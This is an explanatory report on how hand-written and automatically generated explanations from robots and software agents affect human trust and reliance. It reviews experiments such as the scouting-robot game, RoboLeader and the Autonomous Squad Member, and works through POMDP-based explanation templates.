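# Explanations in Human-Agent Teams: Hand-Written and Automatically Generated Explanations and Their Effect on Trust

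## What is an agent's explanation, and when is trust in an agent well calibrated?

A human-agent team is a person and a robot or software agent that depend on each other to complete a task, which distinguishes it from a person using a tool. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define human–AI teaming as people and AI agents "working interdependently toward shared objectives", and add that calling an agent a teammate does not imply that it has human-like agency. In many such teams, the agent recommends and the person decides. Because the agent is sometimes wrong, the person has to judge when to follow it. An explanation is information, given before or with a recommendation, about the agent's reasons for it or how far the person should believe the agent.

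The running example is a simulated scouting robot from *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). In the study's online game, a person searches eight buildings in a foreign town, and the robot scans each building first. The robot has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone. After each scan it declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before entering. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team then has to search the whole town again.

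In one version of the game, the robot's camera is faulty and misses gunmen, so the robot sometimes calls a building safe when it isn't. The person doesn't know about the fault at first, but an explanation might help them discover it.

### Who writes the explanation

The simplest explanation is a fixed text that a person writes before the task. For example, a participant might read before the first building that the camera sometimes misses people in dim rooms. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues used this kind of explanation in a 2003 experiment. According to Wang and colleagues, the text participants read beforehand worked more or less as an excuse for the system's errors, because participants couldn't use it to tell which recommendation to doubt.

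A designer can instead script a message for each event that might come up, such as a line about poor light that appears whenever the light is poor. A person still writes every word, and the program only chooses when to show the message. With a template, a person writes a sentence with a gap in it, and the program fills the gap with a current value. The program does more of the writing if a developer collects explanations that people gave while doing the task themselves and trains it to produce similar sentences for new situations. The developer can also give a description of the agent's situation and action to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which then writes the explanation.

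Most systems mix human and machine authorship. One example is the scout in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016). (A POMDP is a model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is uncertain.) In the robot's statement that it is 67% confident, the researchers wrote the sentence and the robot computed the number. For its report of traces of dangerous chemicals, the researchers wrote the full text for each possible observation, and the robot selected the text that matched its reading. Even when a language model writes the explanation, people decide which facts about the agent to give the model and what to ask it for.

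In this report, an explanation is hand-written if a person composed its content, before or during the task, and generated if a program produces its content at run time. The 67% sentence is generated because a program supplies the number, which changes from building to building, even though a person wrote the rest.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the agent's action. Knowing who or what wrote an explanation is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. A template that prints the robot's own probability is faithful in what it reports. A language model given only the action may write a plausible reason that played no part in producing it, and a hand-written explanation can become outdated when someone replaces the robot's camera. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that explanations constructed after the fact can be incomplete or misleading. In *Trust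 Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) suggest that people need to know both how well a robot works and how well it explains itself, since a robot may classify objects accurately but explain its classifications badly.

Explanations also differ in ways unrelated to who or what wrote them. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, sort the information that can accompany a recommendation by content, form, interactivity and timing, and they identify seven kinds of content alone. The scout could give its confidence, its track record, a similar past case, the sensor reading that most influenced its verdict, the change in readings that would have reversed the verdict, a warning that this building is unlike any it has encountered, or the logic that led to the verdict. The same label can also refer to different content. Two studies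 seemed to agree about the effect of "confidence", but Cancro and colleagues found that the word meant past performance in one and closeness to the training data in the other. If an experiment compares a hand-written text given once at the start with a generated one given at every door, it changes author, content and timing together, so any of the three could explain the result.

### Trust as people state it and as they act on it

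*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to rely on agents they trust, but reliance is a behaviour, and other pressures also affect it. An operator with no time to switch the automation on won't use it, however much they trust it, and a busy operator may hand work to a system they think is mediocre. Researchers therefore measure both trust and reliance.

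Reported trust is trust as people state it in a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues adapted a scale from research on trust inside organisations, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. In Lee and See's summary, ability means the skills and competence to do the job, benevolence is how closely the trusted party's motives match those of the person trusting it, and integrity is how far it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable. Ability is easy to apply to a robot, since it depends on the robot's sensors and judgement. Benevolence corresponds to how heavily the designers set the robot to weigh its teammate's health against lost time. A robot that gives health a low weight may send people unprotected into buildings that are probably dangerous. Integrity is harder to apply, but perhaps it means whether the robot reports what its sensors picked up.

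Participants answered these items on a scale from 1 to 7 after each mission. The researchers analysed only the ability ratings because their explanations concerned only ability. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 studies and found that most used such scales without analysing the parts separately. Two studies that did analyse them separately found that the same intervention affected the parts differently. The wording of a questionnaire can also bias the answers.

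Compliance is the share of a person's decisions that match the agent's recommendations. For example, a person who completes three missions of eight buildings each makes 24 decisions. If 18 of them match the robot's recommendations, compliance is 75%.

Neither number measures whether the agent deserved the trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is. Over-trust is following an agent when it is wrong, such as walking unprotected into a building where the camera missed a gunman. Under-trust is ignoring it when it is right, such as putting on protective gear at every door despite a long run of correct "safe" verdicts.

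That match has to hold at two levels, which Sanneman and Shah call global and local. A person may correctly believe that the scout is right about five times in six and still not know what to do about the café in front of them. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about an agent with 99% accuracy in testing, since that figure doesn't help anyone tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong. To judge a single recommendation, a person needs something more specific, such as knowing that the chemical sensor works and the camera doesn't. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a vehicle with plenty of training data from highways and little from cities, which deserves more trust on the highway than in town. They still see a use for the global level, because nobody can try an agent in every setting beforehand, and in a new one its overall record may be the only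 evidence available.

### Eight right out of ten

Suppose an agent makes ten recommendations, each a choice between two options, and eight are right. One person rejects only the two wrong ones and so gets all ten decisions right, because rejecting the wrong option means choosing the right one. Another person rejects two at random. On average, 6.4 of the eight recommendations they accept are right and 0.4 of the two they reject are wrong, so they make 6.8 correct decisions.

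| Treatment of the ten recommendations | Compliance | Wrong ones followed (of 2) | Right ones rejected (of 8) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the two errors | 80% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects two at random (average) | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Follows all ten | 100% | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Both people who reject two comply 80% of the time, which is also how often the agent is right, so both look perfectly calibrated from compliance alone. Yet the one who rejects at random does worse than someone who follows every recommendation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for an agent that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. The people's accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. This range is widest when compliance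 equals the agent's accuracy, so compliance is least informative when it suggests perfect calibration.

One fix is to count the two kinds of mistake separately, as the third and fourth columns do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports one rate for wrong recommendations that people adopted and another for right ones that they declined, and it restricts both to cases where the person had first chosen differently from the AI. When a person's first choice already agrees with the advice, the final decision doesn't show whether they relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Someone with 80% compliance may have ignored the agent completely and happened to agree with it eight times out of ten. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them had people decide once before seeing the advice and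 again afterwards. The scouting game asks for a single decision, after the robot has given its verdict, so its compliance figures can't separate people who relied on the robot from people who would have made the same choice anyway.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss into two parts. One part comes from following the agent too often or too seldom overall, and the other, called discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. The 3.2 correct decisions that the random doubter gives up are discrimination loss, because the doubter rejected the right number of recommendations, two. The distinction matters in practice because a person who misjudges how good the agent is may only need its accuracy figure, while a person who can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones needs information about the case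 at hand.

They also object to grading people by outcomes alone. Suppose that having to start the town again loses a person ten minutes, while putting on the protective gear takes one. The gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten, so a person who hears with 80% confidence that a building is safe should still wear it. If the robot's confidence is accurate, the building will be safe four times in five, and each time a simple count will record the sensible choice as under-trust. Guo and colleagues would measure mistakes by how much payoff is lost, so that a wrong choice between nearly equal options counts less than a serious mistake.

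Many studies use weaker measures of calibration. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting agreements. In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, the most common method was to compare trust ratings for a reliable system with ratings for an unreliable one. A gap between the ratings shows that people can tell the systems apart, but not whether either rating is right. A rating of 5 out of 7 for a poor robot may be lower than the good robot's and still be far too high. Wischnewski and colleagues left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, reasoning that nobody can judge a rise in trust without knowing what the system can do. That seems right, and it applies to any claim that an explanation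 "improved" trust.

### From explanation to better decisions

Much of the interest in explanations rests on the hypotheses that an explanation improves a person's understanding of the agent, that better understanding brings trust into line with the agent's reliability, and that calibrated trust leads to better decisions. Wang and colleagues assume something similar. They hypothesise that explanations affect trust through understanding, which they call transparency, with team performance as the goal. These hypotheses are plausible, but any one of them can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

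Wang and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". Agreement indicates that participants feel they understand the robot. The researchers acknowledge this, and propose asking people to choose between a chemical suit and body armour, which would show more directly what participants knew about the robot's sensors.

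To test whether understanding calibrates trust, researchers need to know the agent's errors and count over-trust and under-trust separately. A person can understand that the camera is faulty and still go in unprotected to save a minute. Trust can also rise without understanding. Jakubik and colleagues cite the hypothesis that people take explanations as a general sign of competence and then stop checking the recommendations.

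Whether well-placed distrust leads to a better decision depends on the task. In the scouting game, anyone who rejects a wrong "safe" verdict puts on the gear, which is the right decision. With five options instead of two, a person who rejects the agent's wrong answer still has to choose among four others, so the distrust may not improve the decision. Researchers therefore have to measure the decisions directly and compare them with what the agent would have achieved alone.

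Better decisions don't prove that the earlier links held. Wang and colleagues point out that a participant could learn to disregard the robot whenever its stated confidence falls below, say, 75%. That person might choose well at every door and never find out that the camera needed repair.

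## Do explanations written by people improve trust in an imperfect agent?

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran an early test of hand-written explanations, described in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, students at Cameron University viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and indicated whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. An automated aid helped them but was sometimes wrong.

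*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the task used in the group's earlier experiments. Students saw about 200 slides for about three-quarters of a second each, and roughly half contained a soldier. The researchers told them that a program called the contrast detector scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The word "present" appeared with a red circle if the program found one, and "absent" appeared with a green circle if it did not.

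The students expected the program to be highly accurate. In one experiment, the researchers told half of them that their advice would come from the contrast detector and the other half that it would come from a previous participant. They warned both groups that the adviser wasn't perfect. On average, students predicted that the program would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and the person about 46, or 93% and 77% accuracy.

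An aid will disappoint people who expect it to be nearly perfect. In the 2003 studies, students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. An explanation of why the aid might err prevented this. It raised trust in the aid and reliance on it, even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

That effect is valuable when the aid is good, because under-trust can be hard to overcome. In the earlier experiments, some students saw the aid's verdict only after they had given their own. At the end, the researchers offered them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and let them choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Of the students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants explained that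 they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves.

Students who saw the aid's verdict first more often made the opposite mistake and relied on the aid too much, whether its accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. People can therefore over-trust or under-trust an aid on the same kind of task, depending partly on when they see its advice. An explanation that makes people rely more on the aid will help those who trust it too little but hurt those who already trust it too much.

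Suppose a student working alone is right on 75% of the slides. If an explanation persuades the student to follow an aid that is right 90% of the time, the student's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 15 points. The explanation can be true of both aids, since both make mistakes, possibly for the same reason.

### One reason for two hundred answers

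Because students read the explanation beforehand, it also couldn't show them on its own which answers were wrong. If the aid is right on 160 of the 200 slides and the explanation is that shadows can look like people, a student who can't tell which slides have misleading shadows can judge each answer only by the aid's overall accuracy of 80%.

The warning is more useful if the student can see the shadows. If 60 of the slides have heavy shadow and 30 of the aid's 40 errors occur on them, the aid is right on half of the shadowed slides and on 130 of the other 140, or about 93%. A student who notices the shadows can follow the aid on the clear slides and look harder at the rest. But the student needs a warning that names a visible condition and enough time to look for it, and three-quarters of a second isn't much time.

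Without such a cue, the explanation mostly changes how people interpret the errors they see. A student who expected 14 errors and has counted 20 might conclude that the aid is broken. But the same student may regard those errors as normal and keep following the aid after learning that shadows sometimes cause mistakes. This is probably why the explanation protected trust in both good and bad aids, though the results don't establish the mechanism.

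Feedback on an aid's performance is a more direct way to correct a wrong overall impression. The 2001 report describes a follow-up in which students received feedback on the contrast detector's superior performance after each slide, at the end, or both, and this reduced under-trust. Feedback has an advantage over an excuse because it would also show when an aid performs badly.

Ye and Johnson had already reported in 1995 that users accepted advice from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, more readily when the system could explain the advice. This greater acceptance helps users only when the advice is right.

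### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

An obvious improvement is to give people a reason they can check with each recommendation. Much of the work on this came from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014. Situation awareness, a term from research on pilots and other operators, means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

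The model sorts the information a display can give about an agent into three corresponding levels. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the first as the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second is the reasoning behind its choice, including the conditions in the environment that help or constrain it. The third is what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

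At the first level, the scouting robot might report that it has finished scanning the café and recommend protective gear. At the second level, it would add that it detected traces of a dangerous chemical. At the third level, it might also estimate that the search of the café will take four minutes and say that it is unsure about the upper floor. Each level includes the ones below it, so third-level messages are the longest.

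Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "transparency", as Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Wang and colleagues use the word for a person's understanding of the robot, while Chen's group uses it for a quality of the display that is supposed to produce that understanding. A display can therefore be transparent in Chen's sense without helping people understand the robot.

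The model is a checklist for designers rather than a theory of when people will trust correctly. According to the model, more levels should help people understand the agent, and its proponents expect better calibrated trust to follow. Wright and colleagues were more cautious, expecting that giving a reason would help but that further information might overwhelm people and make them defer to the agent.

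### RoboLeader and the detour

Wright and colleagues tested this with RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a team of robots for a human supervisor. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. When the convoy approached a possible danger, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Meanwhile, participants watched the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander. The sessions were long, and five people recruited for the two experiments fell asleep during them.

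Each participant completed three missions. In each mission, RoboLeader suggested six detours, two of which were wrong by design, so it was right on 12 of 18 suggestions. Icons on the map marked possible dangers, and messages from command confirmed them or reported that they had cleared. Participants who kept track of all this information could choose correctly without RoboLeader's advice.

The first experiment had 60 participants, 20 in each of three groups. One group received only the recommendation to change route. The second also received the reason, such as a potential bomb on the road. The third received both, plus the time since RoboLeader had received its information, such as one, four or six hours. Wright and colleagues added the time to encourage people to think about how good the information was.

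A second experiment, with 60 new participants, used the same three groups but gave everyone more information. The map now showed possible dangers on the detour as well as on the original route. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, listing every relevant icon and its weight in the recommendation.

| Experiment and message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Compliance | Reported trust (12–84) |
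|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 80% | 58.6 |
| First: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 67% | 54.4 |
| First: reason and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 77% | 61.6 |
| Second: no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 51% | 51.0 |
| Second: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 51% | 51.8 |
| Second: reason and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 58% | 52.0 |

The compliance column is calculated from the two error columns. The other columns are averages that Wright and colleagues published, and they don't add up exactly.

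In the first experiment, the reason helped participants tell RoboLeader's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Participants who received it accepted about one wrong suggestion in five, compared with more than half among those without it, and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Their compliance of 67% matched how often RoboLeader was right, and this time the match reflected good decisions about individual suggestions. They averaged 15.7 correct decisions, while someone who accepted 12 suggestions at random would make about ten.

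The reason added very little information, because the icon on the map already showed the danger. It probably helped by directing attention. A participant who reads that the detour is due to a potential bomb knows which message from command to look for, and can tell that the suggestion is wrong if command has reported that the threat is over. The students with the contrast detector had no way to make such a check.

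Participants who received reasons didn't take significantly longer to decide or report a significantly higher workload. But the overall gain in correct decisions was smaller than the drop in wrong acceptances, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### More reasoning, more deference

Adding the time of the report undid much of the benefit. The third group accepted 2.65 wrong suggestions on average, more than twice as many as the group with the reason alone. Wright and colleagues interpret this as complacency. They think the time made the message ambiguous because people weren't told how much less to trust a four-hour-old report, and those who weren't sure deferred to the agent.

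Performance within this third group varied a good deal. The group included six of the 12 participants who made all 18 decisions correctly, and the extra detail seems to have suited some people and confused others. The group accepted more wrong suggestions than the group given only the reason, but the two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly. The evidence that the extra detail encouraged deference is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed overall performance.

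There is also some reason to doubt that accepting an unnecessary detour showed complacency. Wright and colleagues had told participants in the first experiment that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so taking it might have seemed like harmless caution, especially to someone who couldn't tell whether a report was out of date. The scoring counted it as a mistake either way, so the scores don't separate participants who were being cautious from those who had stopped paying attention.

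Wright and colleagues treat quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but in their first experiment, the group with the fewest wrong acceptances made them the fastest. People may decide quickly because they aren't thinking or because the reason has made the choice easier, so decision times alone don't show whether people are complacent.

In the second experiment, participants in all three groups accepted few wrong suggestions, so the explanations had little over-trust to correct. But participants rejected around three or four of the 12 right suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment. Knowing about dangers on both routes seems to have made people more willing to overrule RoboLeader, even when it was right. The longer, weighted explanations didn't fix this, and none of the differences between the groups in the table was significant.

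People mostly over-trusted the agent in one setting and mostly under-trusted the same agent in the other, although its accuracy was the same in both. An explanation that helps people catch errors does little for people who already distrust the agent too much. They needed to be convinced that RoboLeader's good suggestions were good, and a list of icons and weights evidently wasn't enough.

All six groups did better than RoboLeader alone, which would have scored 12. It is unknown whether RoboLeader helped them, because neither experiment had a group that chose routes without it. The missing comparison matters most in the second experiment, where people had a lot of information of their own.

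### The group that trusted least

The questionnaires in the first experiment add an awkward result. Participants rated their trust on 12 items after the missions, for a total between 12 and 84. Reported trust was lowest, at 54.4, in the group that was best at rejecting wrong suggestions. It was highest, at 61.6, in the group that received the time as well, and that difference was significant. (The difference between the group with the reason and the group without one was not.)

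Wright and colleagues had predicted the reverse, that a reason would raise trust and too much information would lower it. They suggest that participants who received only the reason were more critical of the agent and that this helped them. A researcher who used only questionnaires would have chosen the wrong display.

The better decisions also came without a measurable gain in understanding. During the missions, command asked participants about their surroundings, the reasons for their choices and what would happen next. The groups didn't differ significantly on the questions about reasons. The group with the longest messages scored higher than the group given only the reason on questions about their surroundings, but Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants were watching their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions.

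The questions may have been too crude to detect the relevant understanding. Participants needed to know which danger a particular suggestion was based on, at the moment when they could use that knowledge. They could know this without understanding the convoy's situation any better in general.

### A robot on the squad

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. In the Army's experiments the robot was simulated, and participants monitored it instead of deciding whether to follow its advice. Its explanations were mostly pictures. Designers chose the icons and what each colour meant, and the program displayed them as the robot moved along its route.

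Boyce and colleagues assigned 45 students to three displays, 15 to each. The simplest showed four green, yellow or red icons for the robot's battery, mechanical condition, perception and communications. The second added zones on the map that could help or harm the robot, such as areas of difficult terrain or possible shelling. The third added the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and marked uncertain zones with faded colours.

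Students completed an 11-item trust questionnaire, scored from 11 to 77, before and after the task. Trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among those who saw the map zones, but fell slightly with the simplest display (from 54.6 to 52.7) and the most detailed one (from 61.5 to 60.1). The change in trust differed significantly between groups, but only barely (p = 0.045), and follow-up comparisons of individual groups found no significant differences. Changes on a second questionnaire, about human-robot trust, did not differ significantly between groups. With 15 people per group, these results are weak evidence for any particular display.

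Students' understanding was similar across the three displays on questions that everyone could answer, with average scores of 78%, 78% and 76%. Boyce and colleagues removed the other questions from the analysis of all three groups because they considered the comparison unfair. For example, the simplest display didn't show why the robot's resources had dropped, and students who used it scored 31% on that question, while those with the second and third displays scored 86% and 79%.

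Later studies of the robot were more favourable to the fullest display. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays and found that trust and situation awareness were highest when the robot gave its predictions as well as its plans and reasons. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot while also looking out for threats. Displays with higher levels of transparency again brought more trust and better situation awareness, with no detectable difference in workload. The two papers share a robot, three authors and a four-display design, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

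These findings are hard to reconcile with RoboLeader's, where people deferred to the agent again when given the most detailed message. One difference may be the purpose of the additional information. A forecast of the robot's battery level tells the person monitoring it something they already want to know, while the age of a report gives them a new question to work out for themselves. A weakness of counting transparency levels is that both additions count as "more transparency".

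The tasks also differ in whether they can show that trust is deserved. A person who monitors a robot and fills in a questionnaire has no wrong recommendation to reject. Higher trust in such a study might be deserved, or the explanation might have raised trust as it would even for a poor aid, an effect that Dzindolet and colleagues observed.

### When the robot makes a mistake

The last study in the Squad Member project had the robot make errors. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) examined how the robot's reliability and the amount of reasoning it shared affected people's view of it. Most earlier research on human-agent teams had used agents that never made mistakes, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019).

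Participants watched simulated soldiers and the robot move through a training course and respond to events. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot occasionally misunderstood a situation and did the wrong thing. The robot always reported its action, the reason for it and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also gave the underlying logic.

The extra logic made little difference. People who had seen the robot make an error rated it less reliable, even when it made no more errors, and reported less trust in it than people who had never seen one. Their ratings recovered slowly as the robot continued without a mistake. They also found the robot less likeable and became less confident in their own judgement of it, and that confidence stayed lower for the rest of the trials.

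Sharing more of its reasoning improved trust in the robot for only one kind of work, collecting or filtering information. Julia Wright, who led the study, suggested that detailed information might reduce the effect of unreliability in certain tasks, and said researchers still needed to learn which ones.

In the experiments with the camouflaged soldier, an explanation did protect trust from errors, but its content was different. Dzindolet's students learned why the aid might go wrong, whereas the Squad Member explained why it acted as it did. When the robot had misunderstood the situation, its explanation would presumably have described the misunderstanding, giving people no reason to think better of it.

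The study also compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The robot gave its reasons in every trial, so the study can't show how people would have reacted to an error with no explanation. The conclusion that reliability matters more than reasoning is fair for the last layer of detail, but it doesn't mean that explanations are useless after an error.

If an error is the first sign that a robot is worse than people thought, they should trust it less, and an explanation that kept them from doing so would be harmful.

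### Why people can't write every explanation in advance

The best result for a hand-written explanation in these experiments still came from RoboLeader's one-line reason, which worked under favourable conditions. The researchers knew all 18 suggestions beforehand and had planted the wrong ones themselves, so they could make sure that each message named the right danger and that participants could check it.

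Designers of an agent in the field have no such list. The scouting robot has three sensors, and if each one either detects something or doesn't, there are eight possible patterns at a single building. For a town of eight buildings, there are 8⁸ possible sequences, or nearly 17 million. If the robot considers earlier buildings when judging the next one, any of those sequences may need a different explanation.

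Instead of writing 17 million messages, a designer would write one sentence for each sensor and let the program choose among them, much as RoboLeader's messages combined a recommendation with the name of a danger. This works when the person only needs to know what the robot detected, but not when they need to know how much each reading counted. Suppose the microphone picks up voices and the camera detects no one. Whether the robot calls the building safe depends on how it weighs the two readings, and the designer can't describe that weighing in a sentence written beforehand.

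Hand-written explanations can also go out of date, even if no one replaces any of the robot's parts, when the robot learns from experience. For example, a statement that the robot relies mainly on its camera stops being true once the robot has missed enough gunmen that it learns to give the camera less weight.

A person could instead watch the robot and write an explanation of each decision as it happens. They would have only seconds before a teammate reaches the door to take in everything the robot senses and work out how it interpreted that information. Someone who could do this reliably could just advise the teammate directly, without explaining the robot's decisions.

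The most serious problem is unforeseen errors. A designer can warn people about dim rooms only after learning that the robot's camera fails in them. The robot can't report unknown faults either, but it can report its current readings and the probabilities it computed from them, which may look odd to a teammate who can see the building. A person can write the explanation in advance and leave blanks for these values, as long as the robot's decision model contains suitable ones.

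## How can a robot generate explanations from its own decision model?

The scouting robot can fill in such blanks because Wang and colleagues built it as a POMDP. The model contains numbers for how likely each danger is, how often the sensors are wrong and how much each outcome matters. The robot uses these numbers to choose its recommendation, so a program can put the same numbers into sentences. Earlier researchers had generated explanations for expert systems and for Markov decision problems. The agent in a Markov decision problem always knows the true state of the world, but the scout doesn't know what is behind the door.

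Wang and colleagues built the robot with PsychSim, a program for simulating social behaviour. People who use such simulations need to find out why an agent behaved oddly before they can correct it (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*), so PsychSim lets them inspect its agents' reasoning. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes the branching tree of expected values that PsychSim gives developers. Someone about to enter a building can't stop to read such a tree, so the researchers turned parts of the model into sentences.

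### The six parts of the model

A POMDP has six parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, observations, an observation function and rewards.

A state is one complete way the world could be. For the scout robot, it includes the robot's and its teammate's locations, whether each building contains gunmen or chemicals, the teammate's health and the time elapsed. The robot's actions are to move to another location or to declare a building safe or dangerous. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Moving always succeeds in this model. The effect of a declaration is less certain because the teammate may ignore it, but declaring a building safe when it contains chemicals is likely to harm the teammate's health.

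Observations are the readings the sensors can return, and the observation function gives the probability of each reading in each state. If the building contains chemicals, the chemical sensor will probably detect them, but it might miss them (a false negative). It might also report chemicals when there are none (a false positive).

Each state has a numerical reward, which is highest when the teammate has searched every building, rises with the teammate's health and falls as time passes. Designers choose how much weight each factor gets. If they give time a low weight, the robot may scan a building repeatedly to become almost certain before recommending that anyone go in.

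### From sensor readings to a recommendation

The robot can't observe the true state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After a reading, it multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting that reading in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to one. In symbols, the new belief b′(s) is proportional to O(reading | s) × b(s), as long as the state hasn't changed.

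In an example with invented numbers, the robot starts with even odds that there is a gunman in the café. According to its observation function, the camera misses 5% of gunmen and never raises a false alarm. The camera then detects no gunman. This reading has a probability of 0.05 if there is a gunman and 1 if there isn't, so the odds of a gunman fall to 0.05 to 1, which is a probability of about 5%.

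The microphone then picks up talk that is eight times as likely if a gunman is present as if not. If the two sensors err independently, this multiplies the odds of a gunman by eight, giving 0.4 to 1. The probability of a gunman is now 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%, so the robot is about 71% confident that the café is safe.

But if the camera really misses 30% of gunmen, a robot using that figure would reach a very different belief from the same readings.

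| Probability of a gunman | Robot's figure: camera misses 5% | True figure: camera misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 50% | 50% |
| After the camera detects no one | 5% | 23% |
| After the microphone picks up the talk | 29% | 71% |

The robot chooses a recommendation by comparing the expected reward of each declaration. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 3 for an injury and 1 for the time spent on protective gear, and the teammate always follows the advice. With a 29% chance of danger, declaring the café safe has an expected penalty of 0.29 × 3, or about 0.9, while declaring it dangerous has a penalty of 1, so the robot declares it safe. With the correct miss rate in its observation function, the expected penalty for declaring the café safe would be about 2.1, and the robot would declare it dangerous instead.

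The robot's decision depends on the weights as much as on its belief. If it treated an injury as ten times as bad as wearing the gear, it would declare the café dangerous even with its original belief of 29%.

The actual robot looks further ahead than this. It simulates the immediate effect of each action and a limited number of further steps, then adds up the rewards. It repeats this calculation for its current belief at each decision, because finding the best action for every possible belief in advance would take far more computation.

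### Six kinds of message

Wang and colleagues wrote templates for six kinds of message, each of which exposes one part of the model.

| Message | Part of the model | Example | What the program supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Actions | The doctor's office is safe | The phrase for the chosen action |
| Confidence | States | The robot is 67% confident in this | Its belief that the building is safe |
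| Likely outcome | Transition probabilities | There is a 33% chance of injury without gear | The probability of injury |
| Sensor reading | Observations | The sensors found traces of chemicals | The phrase for the reading |
| Sensor error rate | Observation function | The camera will miss gunmen 30% of the time | The miss rate in the model |
| Expected reward | Rewards | Going in without gear is dangerous, but gear takes time | A favourable or unfavourable phrase for each goal |

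The probability of injury is Σₛ b(s) × Pr(harm | s, no protection). The program multiplies the robot's belief in each state by the chance of harm to an unprotected person in that state, then adds the results. In the café, if a gunman always harms someone without gear and nothing else does, the sum is 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0, or 29%. If a gunman harmed only nine unprotected people in ten, it would be 26%. In the scouting game, danger is always fatal without gear, so the injury message contains the same information as the confidence message but presents it as a risk to the person rather than as the robot's certainty.

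To calculate the sensor error rate, the program considers every state in which a gunman is at the robot's location. It adds up the probabilities of all readings other than "gunman" and divides by the total for all readings. The result is the average miss rate according to the model.

The robot computes separate expected rewards for keeping its teammate alive and for finishing quickly, but it selects a sentence based only on whether each is positive or negative. This makes the expected-reward message less exact than it looks. For example, a person wrote the sentence in which the robot says the gear will slow its teammate down "a little", and the wording would be the same if the gear took ten minutes.

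The confidence message is also a simplification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probability and confidence generally differ and that they use one to approximate the other. A figure of 71% might come from two sensors that disagree or from a single mediocre one, and the teammate can't tell which.

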